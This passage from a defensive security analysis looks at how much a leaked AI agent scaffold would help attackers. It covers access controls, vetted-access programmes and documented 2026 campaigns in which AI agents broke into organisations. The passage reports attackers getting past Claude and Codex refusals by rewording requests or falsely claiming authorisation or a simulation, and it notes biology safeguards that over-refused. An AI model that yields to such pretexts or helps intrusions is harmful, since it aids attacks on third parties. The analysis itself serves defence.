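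Training a model in several scaffolds also makes it less dependent on any one of them. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training an open-weight Qwen model in a scaffold called ZeroClaw raised its score there by 13.5 points, but by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two scaffolds not used in training. Training it in all three gave better results in each, including a gain of 20.3 points in Codex. Models that haven't been fine-tuned seem less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. In *DCAS* (2026), every such model's score varied less between scaffolds than any fine-tuned model's did.

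*CoTrace* (2026) gives the clearest picture of such a tie. The experiment alternated between improving a scaffold and training Qwen3.5-9B to work in it, using command-line tasks. One version of the model learned from recordings of successful runs (supervised training), while another learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The researchers then tested both versions on 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, first in the third-party scaffold mini-SWE-agent and then in the scaffold that had developed alongside each model:

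| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Third-party scaffold | Co-evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| Supervised training | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% |

Supervised training lowered the model's score in the third-party scaffold by 10 points. The trained model submitted nothing on 155 of the 300 issues there, compared with 64 in its own scaffold. The fixes it did submit in the third-party scaffold succeeded about as often as the untrained model's. The co-evolved scaffolds also helped the untrained model a little, so not all of the 10-point recovery came from a better match between model and scaffold. Reinforcement learning caused no comparable loss, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on the training method.

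These results show that a model can depend on its scaffold. Judging the risk of a leak also requires knowing whether the scaffold depends on the model, and *CoTrace* includes a small test of this. On 102 command-line tasks, the trained model solved 82 in the old scaffold and 86 in a new one that the search had developed around that model. The untrained model solved 78 in the old scaffold and 82 in the new one. Both models therefore solved four more tasks in the new scaffold, so the model-scaffold interaction was zero. This is only one comparison between two versions of the same model, and reruns varied by about two tasks, but the results give no sign that training a model inside a scaffold makes the scaffold useless to other models.

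A thief can also train a downloaded model to suit the stolen scaffold. In *CoTrace*, the supervised version took five rounds at about 47 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). That is about 235 GPU-hours in total, or a little over a day on a machine with eight chips. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the training would cost about $700, plus fees for the commercial model that proposed the scaffold edits. Getting enough tasks could be a bigger obstacle, because the experiment drew on a pool of about 2,200, each with an automatic checker.

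The results also depend on the model. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing from supervised training but solved 12 more tasks after reinforcement learning. Changing the model and scaffold together may work best. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), training a 9-billion-parameter model while adapting its scaffold beat training the model alone by 6.4 to 12.6 points on three sets of coding tasks.

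### Binding a scaffold to its model on purpose

A developer might try to turn these ties into a defence by designing a scaffold that works badly with any model but its own. It could invent a private format for tool requests, hand part of the work to a specially trained helper model, or tune every prompt to one model's habits. Each of these gives the thief something to rebuild, but each also gives the developer extra work whenever it changes its own model:

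| Type of binding | What the thief must rebuild | What the developer must redo for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Private tool format | A translator from the usual format | Train the new model to use the private format |
| Fine-tuned helper model | A substitute helper | Retest the helper and perhaps retrain it |
| Prompts tuned to one model | The prompts, with a refitting loop | Retune the prompts |

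A private format is probably easy to defeat because the scaffold has to contain the code that reads it, so anyone who steals the scaffold gets the full specification. In Kim and colleagues' household simulation, a request to go to a drawer could take three forms, depending on the set of tools. Changing the form confused trained models, but a short program could translate one form into another. The developer would have to train every new model in the private format. If that training resembled the supervised training in *CoTrace*, the model might also get worse in customers' own scaffolds, which would matter to a company that sells access to the model.

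A helper model, which might summarise the record or choose between proposed actions, is a better obstacle if the developer stores its weights separately from the scaffold. At two bytes per parameter, a helper with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes, about 400 times the size of Codex, so limits on outgoing data give it some protection. The thief could ask a general model to do the same job, or train a replacement. Training would be much easier if the stolen files included examples of the helper's inputs and outputs, so the developer should store those separately too. To estimate how much the scaffold depends on the helper, the developer can replace the helper with a good open-weight model and measure how far the agent's score falls.

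Tuned prompts offer the least protection, since a refitting loop rewrites them. Yang and colleagues' $60 per pairing is a reasonable first estimate of the refitting cost for short, repetitive work. Tuning may still be worth doing because it makes the scaffold work better with the developer's own model, but the developer shouldn't count it as a security measure.

All three bindings also create work for the developer more often than for the thief. Shah and Kathrotia note that updating a model's weights changes how it fails and can make older scaffold checks obsolete. A company that releases several models a year would have to renew its bindings each time, while the thief can refit the scaffold once and keep the same downloaded model for as long as it is good enough.

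These studies show what happens when researchers change a format or swap a model and leave the mismatch in place. A thief would have no reason to leave it, and none of the studies tested a deliberate binding against someone determined to remove it. A developer that wants to rely on binding should first give a skilled engineer the bound scaffold, the best open-weight model, a rented coding model and a fixed budget, then record the agent's score after a day, a week and a month. Until it has those results, it should assume that binding delays a thief but does not make the leak less severe.

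## Checking whether access-controlled tools keep a leaked scaffold from working

Binding is a weak defence mainly because the thief ends up with most of the parts. A developer can instead move a function that the scaffold needs onto a server, making it an access-controlled tool, so that a stolen copy contains only the code that calls it.

The scaffold sends the server a request with a credential, such as a key that identifies the caller. The server checks whether that caller may make the request, counts it against a limit, logs it, does the work and returns the result. If the operator cancels the credential, the next request fails. Carter and Butchello (2026) give the main argument for hosting a risky tool this way in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, which is that once a developer has released everything openly,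 it can't take the tool back, and users can strip out any safeguards.

A rule on the server is also harder to bypass than the scaffold's own permission checks, because a thief can't edit it. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers tool access well suited to conventional controls that permit or block an action. But the defence fails if the thief can do without the tool or find another one, so the developer has to test for both possibilities.

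### Running the scaffold with the tool, without it and with a substitute

The test runs the scaffold on the same tasks in three configurations: with the tool, without it, and with the best free substitute that a thief could get. The developer also needs the base scaffold's score, and should use a model that a thief could use. These figures are invented:

| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
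| Base scaffold | 20% |
| Leaked scaffold with the tool | 60% |
| Leaked scaffold without the tool | 30% |
| Leaked scaffold with a free substitute | 50% |

With the tool, the leaked scaffold gains 40 points over the base. Without it the gain is 10 points, so denying access removes 30 of the 40 points, or 75%. With the substitute the gain is 30 points, so denial removes only 10 of the 40, or 25%. In general,

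share of the gain removed = (A − X) / (A − B)

where A is the score with the tool, B is the base score, and X is the score without the tool or with the substitute.

A developer who skipped the third run would think the defence is three times as strong as it is. The 75% figure still applies until the thief has connected a substitute. That might take anywhere from an afternoon to a year, so the developer should record how long its own testers took to connect one.

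The substitute may help the base scaffold too. If it raised the base score from 20% to 35%, the leaked scaffold would score only 15 points higher than what the thief could have built without it, and that difference is the marginal uplift.

In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran much the same three configurations on a harmless agent that answers questions by querying databases. One of its tools translates requests from business terms into SQL, the standard database language. The agent can see the database's real table and column names only in the translated query. As the substitute, they used a lookup that returned those names but translated nothing.

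On 197 tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B scored 45.0% with the translator, 9.6% without it, and 57.9% with the lookup instead. The agent did better without the translator as long as it could see the names, so testing only the translator's removal makes it look more necessary than it is. The lookup beat the translator in all eight settings tested, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

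A developer protecting this agent should therefore guard the names rather than the translation. A thief without the names would stay near 9.6%. But Khoeurn and colleagues generated their lookup with a single script from files that describe the database, and a thief who found those files next to the scaffold could do the same.

The effect of removing the translator also depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 58.2% of the same tasks without it. On a second set of databases, where the real names resembled the business terms, the model solved 76.8% without the translator. When the researchers replaced every real name with a meaningless code, its score without the translator fell to 22.2%, while its score with the translator fell only from 88.4% to 87.4%. Denying access to a tool does the most damage when the tool returns facts that the model can't guess. Stronger models can probably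 guess more, so a test on today's open-weight models may overstate how well the defence will work against next year's.

### Missing tools in hacking and chemistry agents

The published evidence on agents closer to dangerous work is cruder. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) examined why earlier agents had failed at security puzzles. Often the model had identified the right technique but lacked a specialist tool or couldn't install a software library it needed. On one puzzle, an agent worked out that it had to factor a large number, but ran out of time because it didn't look the answer up in an online database. The models date from the GPT-4 period, and a missing library would probably not stop a current one. These tools are also available to anyone, so an operator couldn't have kept them from someone who stole the scaffold.

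*El Agente Estructural* (2026) describes a test of an agent that edits molecular structures. Its developers disabled the dedicated editing tools but let the agent write its own Python code with free chemistry libraries, which came close to giving it a substitute. On one test molecule, the agent could generally still build and attach the required groups, but it was less reliable at finding the right positions for them. Its average run time rose from about 15 seconds to 92. The delay wouldn't deter a thief, but misplaced groups are a bigger problem because they produce a different molecule. However, a thief who could check the structures could run the agent again.

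Comparable figures for biology agents are hard to find, and nobody seems to have published the full three-run test on an agent built for dangerous work.

ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that Bran, Schwaller and colleagues introduced in 2023, connected GPT-4 to expert chemistry tools. The public code came with a warning that it lacked some of the tools in the paper, because of restrictions on the use of outside services, and would not give the same results. The restrictions came from the services' terms and had little to do with safety, so anyone who arranged their own access could add the missing tools.

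Coscientist, built by Boiko, Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and published the same year, used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and run them on laboratory equipment. Citing safety, its developers released a simplified version and said they would withhold the full code and prompts until the United States had developed AI regulations. They also said that others could reproduce the work with existing agent frameworks. That weakens the case for withholding the code, but anyone reproducing the work would still have needed a laboratory.

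### Which tools are hardest to replace

**Databases and search.** A thief who loses access to one web search service can connect another by changing a few lines of code. A private database is harder to replace if it holds unpublished results. The operator then has to limit how much each request returns, because a user who can download the whole database no longer needs the service.

Some developers restrict access to specialised models. Google DeepMind, for example, offers its protein-design model AlphaProteo only to selected researchers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study it cites found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. A thief who is denied one model may therefore be able to use a free one instead. Withholding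 a model's weights also achieves little if its code and training data are public, because a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent, as Carter and Butchello point out. A model trained on new experimental data is much harder to replace.

**Laboratories and test environments.** A thief can't download a laboratory or the DNA a biology agent might need for an experiment. Companies that make DNA to order often ask customers for proof that their institution is legitimate and for a biosafety officer's signature before filling a high-risk order. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that orders split into fragments or redesigned with AI can evade screening. A hacking agent's test environment, by contrast, is usually just software, so a thief can set up a practice network at home.

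**The main model's own interface.** A scaffold scores zero without a model, so only the run with a substitute is informative here, and that run is the transfer test described earlier. In Huang and colleagues' results, a thief who had to run the scaffold with GLM-5 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex would lose 7.3 points, about a quarter of the 30.6-point gain over GLM-5 in the base scaffold. This figure is rough and will change with each new open-weight model.

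Laboratories and suppliers of physical material are the hardest for a thief to replace, followed by models and databases built on unpublished experiments, because replacing either takes slow physical work. A leading model costs far more to train than most of these tools cost to build, but it is easier to replace because companies keep releasing models that are nearly as good for free. Controlling access to tools is therefore a more promising defence for a biology or chemistry scaffold than for a hacking scaffold, which needs little besides software and a good model.

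### How vetted access works now

OpenAI announced its first programme for vetting users for cyber work, a pilot around GPT-5.3-Codex, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI and Anthropic now both run programmes with several tiers. Approval mostly reduces refusals on models that the public can also use. For instance, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, available only to vetted organisations, as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2.

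Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
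| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a company's internal testing team needs evidence of an established security programme, plus professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report. The organisation must also attest to certain protections, including background checks on staff. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

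OpenAI's tiers are Daybreak Blue, which individuals can apply for, and Daybreak Red, which is for organisations. Its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue. Using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval on top of Red, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from approved network addresses. Individuals must register at least one physical security key with their account but can keep other secure sign-in methods.

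Anthropic and OpenAI both keep records by default. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic stores prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days, then deletes them. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor records held on the customer's own infrastructure. Approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt a customer from OpenAI's data retention.

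Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. At OpenAI, an individual who turns off the required account security can lose approval, and then has to verify their identity again with no guarantee of regaining access.

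Vetting for biological tools is less developed. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. Carter and Butchello propose a general scheme with four levels of risk. At the highest level, someone who wants a copy of the whole model must show a specific project that needs it, with evidence such as grant documents. Someone who only sends requests to a hosted version needs a verified identity and a plausible reason. The rule for hosted access is lighter because the operator can watch what the user does.

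The closest thing to a whole agent designed this way is a planned platform for vaccine development. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe how the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) plans to require stricter checks for riskier data and tools, and possibly to have an automated agent watch for misuse. Technical development has only just begun, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

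### Borrowed and stolen accounts

A thief who has the scaffold may also be able to get an account. *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes tests of when models should refuse biology questions, notes that users share credentials, applicants fake their details, and an operator can verify who someone is without learning what they intend. For example, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) reports that one researcher in a region where Claude isn't available reached it through rented computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, which made it harder to tell who was asking for what.

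The current programmes have rules against this. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling access or passing along other people's requests. Under its programme, Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a customer's own customers prompt the model. It does approve some defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. A stolen account for one of those products would be worth much less to a thief than one with direct access to the model.

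Access controls fail most simply when the stolen scaffold contains a working key. Short-lived keys limit the damage. Anthropic requires Defense Access keys to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 that tier will no longer accept them. Restricting access to approved network addresses also helps, because a copied key won't work from anywhere else. Neither measure stops a thief who is still inside the developer's network and can send requests from there.

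### Leaked interfaces and late revocation

The stolen scaffold also shows the thief what to rebuild, because it has to contain the tool's name, arguments and result format, and often a paragraph telling the model when to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a technique can leak even through a glimpse of someone's screen, and a written interface reveals far more than a glimpse would. If the thief also has records of past requests and results, they can ask a coding model to write a replacement and check it against the recorded results. Developers should store those records separately, as they should a helper model's examples, and should not count on an interface staying secret.

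A leaked interface doesn't help a thief much when the tool's value lies in its data. A thief who knows that a function takes a protein sequence and returns a measured toxicity score still has none of the scores. The thief could collect them with a stolen account, though, so the tool's operator needs usage limits as well as identity checks.

Suppose a service allows each account 500 requests a day and the operator takes 20 days to notice that an account has been stolen. By then the thief can have collected 10,000 results, which remain usable after the account is shut off. If the job needed only 50 results, the thief could have finished on the first day, and revoking access would come too late to prevent it. The developer should estimate how many requests a harmful job would take and, if normal work allows, set the daily limit well below that number. Carter and Butchello report that even simple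 monitoring of the number and pattern of requests can flag unusual use.

If the operator deletes its records after 30 days, a developer that takes three months to discover a theft may also be unable to find out what the thief did in the first two months.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers the related problem of giving outside experts access to test unreleased models. It lists compromised credentials and lingering access among the main risks, and one of its principles is to grant access for a limited time. An agent's permission could be limited further, to a single task, and expire as soon as the task is done. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as an open research problem, partly because it interferes with recurring jobs, which are a major reason people use agents.

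### The cost to honest users

Access controls also block people who have done nothing wrong. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85% in testing, mostly to spare users with ordinary health and educational questions. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the earlier switches were unnecessary.

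Approved users can lose access because of a provider's error. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told the affected users to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user described working normally one day in August and being judged ineligible the next.

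Record-keeping puts off some customers. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic spoke to more than 100 businesses and found that many, especially in regulated industries, struggled to use models that required Anthropic to keep their data. Vetting also tends to favour people at rich, established institutions. Carter and Butchello are concerned about researchers in newer or poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South, and several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria for that reason. The checks also cost money, and a small academic group with high staff turnover may be unable to sustain them.

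A hosted tool can also become unavailable to everyone at once. Anthropic abruptly withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 (Willing, 2026, *Fable 5's Double Exposure*) and prepared to restore global access only after the United States lifted export controls (Turner, *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*). Any agent that relied on Fable 5 alone would have stopped working in the meantime.

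Most of these drawbacks are much smaller for a scaffold that a company uses only internally. Its honest users are a few dozen employees whose identities the company already knows, so it can require physical keys, approved machines and low daily limits without turning away customers. The engineers will lose some time when the service is down or a limit is too tight. For a scaffold built for dangerous work, that loss is minor if the three-run test shows that no free substitute performs nearly as well as the tool.

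## Comparing the leaked scaffold with those attackers can already get

A leaked scaffold's marginal uplift depends on what attackers would otherwise have used. In the attacks that researchers documented in 2026, that was usually a free agent or an ordinary coding product. A developer can calculate the uplift like this:

marginal uplift = best over r of score(r, h) − best over r and f of score(r, f)

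Here h is the leaked scaffold, r is any model the attacker can use, and f is any scaffold the attacker already has or could download.

The developer needs to test several free scaffolds, because comparing against a poor one inflates the result. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six open-source scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, in which the same model's success rate varied by up to 44 points. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran two Chinese models on ProgramBench, where the agent has to write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one:

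| Scaffold | Score with Qwen3.7-Max | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness, built for the study | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

With Qwen3.7-Max, Claude Code scored over 9 points more than mini-SWE-agent but less than 1 point more than OpenCode, which is also free. On this kind of work, comparing the leaked Claude Code scaffold with mini-SWE-agent alone would overestimate the uplift more than tenfold.

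Other comparisons of coding products also find small gaps. METR could not show that Claude Code or Codex beat its own general scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) puts companies' self-reported scores 2–4% above the best open-source results for the same generation of Claude and Gemini models. It attributes the difference partly to extra computing, which an attacker could buy. A private hacking scaffold could outperform the free ones by much more, but no public comparison has tested one.

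Some attackers also build their own scaffolds. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* discusses GTG-1002, a campaign disclosed in 2025 in which a skilled team connected a leading model to purpose-built coordinating software. A group like that would gain less from a leak than someone starting with a free AI agent.

### Attacks with free scaffolds

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one such attacker in July 2026. This Chinese-speaking hacker ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, a free general-purpose agent. The hacker used one skill that came with Hermes and added only two custom skills and a free connector to a search engine for internet-facing systems.

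In a session from May that Unit 42 reconstructed, the agent failed to exploit a known flaw in one program, then surveyed ten kinds of software and switched to a more promising target. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 systems it had found, identified three that ran vulnerable versions, and failed to break into any of them. The attack required a certain feature to be open without a login, which it wasn't on these systems. A better scaffold couldn't have made the attack work on them, although it might have made the agent check for the feature before choosing its targets.

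All the confirmed successes came from campaigns the hacker ran manually, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 machines. Codex may have helped with these campaigns. The hacker had given it access to the folders used for developing attacks, but Unit 42 recovered no chat logs.

Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a four-day attack on government bodies in Taiwan in July 2026, in which the operator added more to Hermes Agent. The operator combined it with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, and with decision software that coordinated up to eight sub-agents at once. Starting from one government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records.

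Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack in August, but the technical account comes from a single company, Dream Security, which analysed a 160-megabyte archive from the operation. The attackers used familiar techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Of the additions in these cases, the coordinating software comes closest to a private scaffold, but nobody has tested how much it helped.

Tenable, which sells security products, compared this operator with Unit 42's hacker and a third, unrelated attacker. It judged all three about equally capable and attributes this to the free tools they all used. If that is right, the Taiwan operator's extra software made little difference. But the three attackers had different goals and targets, so the comparison is weak evidence.

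The case with the most victims involved Cairn, an open-source platform that gives AI agents a goal and records what they find. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Cairn to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. The hacker wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and the agents appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. Since late September they had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, and a successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours.

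Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the campaign by scanning the internet for exposed copies of Cairn. Reuters then identified the victims from the hacker's Cairn records. Four companies acknowledged an incident, and a fifth, the engine maker Cummins, was investigating one. For most of the other victims, the evidence comes from those records. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The appliance maker SharkNinja said its affected site held only product support information.

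Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a separate campaign that used a modified Cairn. According to Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), the attackers added a pack of hacking skills that the public version lacks. In August and September they ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access to or took data from 10. They often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, although in one operation they supplied previously collected passwords.

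When DeepSeek V4 Flash failed against a target, these attackers appear to have tried again with the stronger V4 Pro in the same scaffold. Unit 42 concluded that AI had let them attack more organisations but had not made the attacks more complex, since the attacks relied on familiar flaws.

Amazon's security team found a possible exception. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that Cairn may have found a previously unknown flaw during attacks on universities in East Asia. Some of its attempts failed, including one that took 148 actions over 16 hours and another that tried over 30,000 combinations of login details over more than six hours.

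Several other reports from autumn 2026 describe similar attacks. Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) covers a criminal case involving Hermes Agent and DeepSeek. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers a campaign that used a different agent system. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked several campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into systems with standard tools.

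### Attacks with commercial coding agents

Other attackers used coding products that anyone can buy. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* summarises an investigation by the research group OALABS, which analysed more than 1,000 sessions from one attacker's Claude Code and Codex agents. Claude Code did nearly all of the hacking, often from vague orders. It looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data.

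The attacker's only addition to the scaffold seems to have been a false claim that the work was authorised. Over the 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, and the attacker got around most of them by rewording the request. The logs document breaches of at least 14 companies, but OALABS found nothing to confirm that the attacker made money from them.

This attacker was using a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer, and the attacker's folder contained other stolen installations. Working access to a strong model was probably worth more to someone like this than any improvement to the scaffold.

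The ransomware group Aur0ra used Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, in attacks on at least seven companies between April and May 2026. The security company Gambit found 28 chat sessions on a server the group had accidentally exposed. In a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Gambit said the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, already an old model, and that the hackers got it to help by claiming the targets were part of a simulation.

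Reuters identified six of the victims from the chats, but couldn't determine how much Cursor had contributed to the break-ins or whether every break-in led to stolen data. Gambit's director of threat intelligence estimated that Cursor made the hackers 30–50% faster than they would have been doing the same steps by hand. That is the only figure for an agent's benefit in these reports. Nobody has measured a better scaffold's advantage over Cursor.

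### What a better scaffold might have added

These attacks show that criminals don't need a leaked scaffold to do serious harm. They are much weaker evidence of how much worse a leak would make things, partly because investigators caught these attackers through mistakes. Aur0ra left a server open. Hermes Agent exposed its operator by starting a file server in the operator's home folder. OALABS got its logs because the attacker had put the agents on someone else's machine, and the owner noticed. A careful group with a private scaffold is less likely to appear in such reports, so free software was probably used in a smaller share of all attacks than of known ones.

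A developer can still use the figures to work out who would benefit from a better scaffold. Fagerland estimated that the hacker who attacked 1,200 sites had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $4 per site attempted and $50 per success. Roughly one attempt in 12 succeeded. If a stolen scaffold doubled the success rate at the same cost per attempt, the hacker would get about 200 victims for $5,000. With free Cairn, the hacker could reach the same number by spending another $5,000 to attack another 1,200 similar sites. For a criminal who doesn't care which companies are hit, doubling the success rate would help about as much as doubling the number of sites attacked, as long as there are enough weak sites left.

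An attacker who wants to break into one particular university can't switch to an easier target if the free scaffold fails after 16 hours. A leaked scaffold that succeeded where Cairn failed would give this attacker a new ability, unless a stronger model or more attempts would also have succeeded.

Failed attacks are therefore more useful than successful ones for judging a private scaffold. A developer could build practice networks that resemble targets on which Cairn and Hermes Agent failed, then run the free scaffolds and its own on them with the same models and token budgets. The developer should first spend a few days improving the free scaffolds, since the attackers in three of these cases had added their own skills or coordinating software. If the private scaffold breaks into networks that the free ones never do, it provides a large marginal uplift, even if many attackers already succeed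 without it.

### How soon others can rebuild it

Even a large advantage may be temporary, because free scaffolds can catch up and newer models may do as well without the stolen one.

Hu and colleagues' NanoHarness is a better guide to what people can rebuild from general knowledge of a scaffold's design than the rewrites of Claude Code, which programmers made from the leaked source within days. Hu and colleagues started with mini-SWE-agent and added simple versions of five parts found in commercial agents: file tools, a way to shorten the session history, a task list, sub-agents, and written skills that the agent loads when needed. On ProgramBench, NanoHarness achieved 78% of Claude Code's gain over mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.7-Max and 81% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

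Most of the benefit seems to have come from a few choices. Sub-agents with roles written for this benchmark, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the score by 5.9 points with Qwen and 4.5 with DeepSeek when added alone. General-purpose sub-agents lowered the score, and so did shortening the record, apparently because this removed details the agent needed later. So an outsider who knows that a good scaffold uses sub-agents still has to find out which ones help.

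Hu and colleagues don't report how long the rebuilding took. They also had public products to imitate and a benchmark that scored every attempt. Rebuilding an unseen scaffold for dangerous work would be harder, especially if its value comes from expert procedures. An automatic loop like the one in *Self-Harness* could find some of the same improvements without access to the original, but only for work that a program can check.

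Attackers' own tools give a rough idea of how fast free scaffolds are catching up. The GTG-1002 team needed purpose-built software, and people still chose the targets, checked the results and made the key decisions. By August 2026, less than a year after that campaign became public, attackers could give a lightly modified Cairn a domain name and a goal and leave it to work. But models also improved greatly in between, so free scaffolds may have caught up less than this suggests.

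A stolen scaffold doesn't necessarily fall behind as its developer releases new versions. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on 50 tasks with the same model. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens but did not solve significantly more of the tasks. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several percentage points, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a leak is harmless just because the stolen version is six months old.

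### Whether newer models still need the scaffold

The most direct evidence on this comes from Hu and colleagues, who compared the same scaffolds on weaker and stronger models, starting with published results from SWE-bench Verified. The first row of this table gives each model's score in mini-SWE-agent, and the other rows give the gain in points from using a more elaborate scaffold. "Tools" is the name of an entry on the benchmark's leaderboard.

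| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| SWE-agent | +9.6 | +4.1 | no result |
| OpenHands | +13.6 | +5.5 | no result |
| Tools | +10.4 | +7.5 | +5.6 |

All the gains shrank, as did the share of failures each scaffold removed. OpenHands removed 29% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures but 16% of Sonnet 4's, so newer models did benefit less from it. Tools removed 22%, 21% and 17%, a much smaller decline.

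These figures also show how a thief's position changes when a new model comes out. If OpenHands had been a secret scaffold stolen in early 2025, the thief could have scored 66.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which scored 67.6% in the simple scaffold mini-SWE-agent, so anyone with access to both could beat the thief's earlier score. But the thief could switch models too. With Sonnet 4, OpenHands scored 70.4%, which was 5.5 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with the same model. That lead was less than half of what it had been one model generation earlier.

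Hu and colleagues then ran their own tests on 300 harder software issues. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. Liu and Han found that 13% of results flipped between reruns, so a change of that size could easily be chance. Among DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the oldest, larger for the middle ones and almost zero for the newest, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

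The trend reversed on more open-ended work. In samples from ProgramBench and from GitTaskBench, where agents have to work out how to use existing code for a new purpose, weaker models did no better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and only the stronger models consistently benefited. The samples were small (70 and 54 tasks), but both model families showed the same pattern.

Starace's results on general-assistant questions are similar. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13 for the much stronger Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap once attempts spoiled by the software defect were excluded. Shah and Kathrotia reach broadly the same conclusion from the literature, that extra structure helps weak models with simple tasks and strong models with complex ones.

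However, a model's ability alone doesn't predict how much it gains from a better scaffold. In *HarnessX* (2026), automatically improving the scaffold helped the weakest of three models most on every benchmark, but the gain for a single model also varied by task. GPT-5.4 gained nothing on GAIA and 20.9 points in the ALFWorld household simulation.

A stolen scaffold for routine software repair therefore probably loses much of its value within one or two model generations. Breaking into an unfamiliar network is more like the open-ended tasks, with many possible approaches and many steps, so a good scaffold for it could become more useful as open-weight models improve. This is only an analogy, because nobody seems to have published a test of one hacking scaffold across several model generations. Irregular found that success on its hardest hacking tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about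 60% by late that year, but it credits better models, training data and scaffolds without separating their effects.

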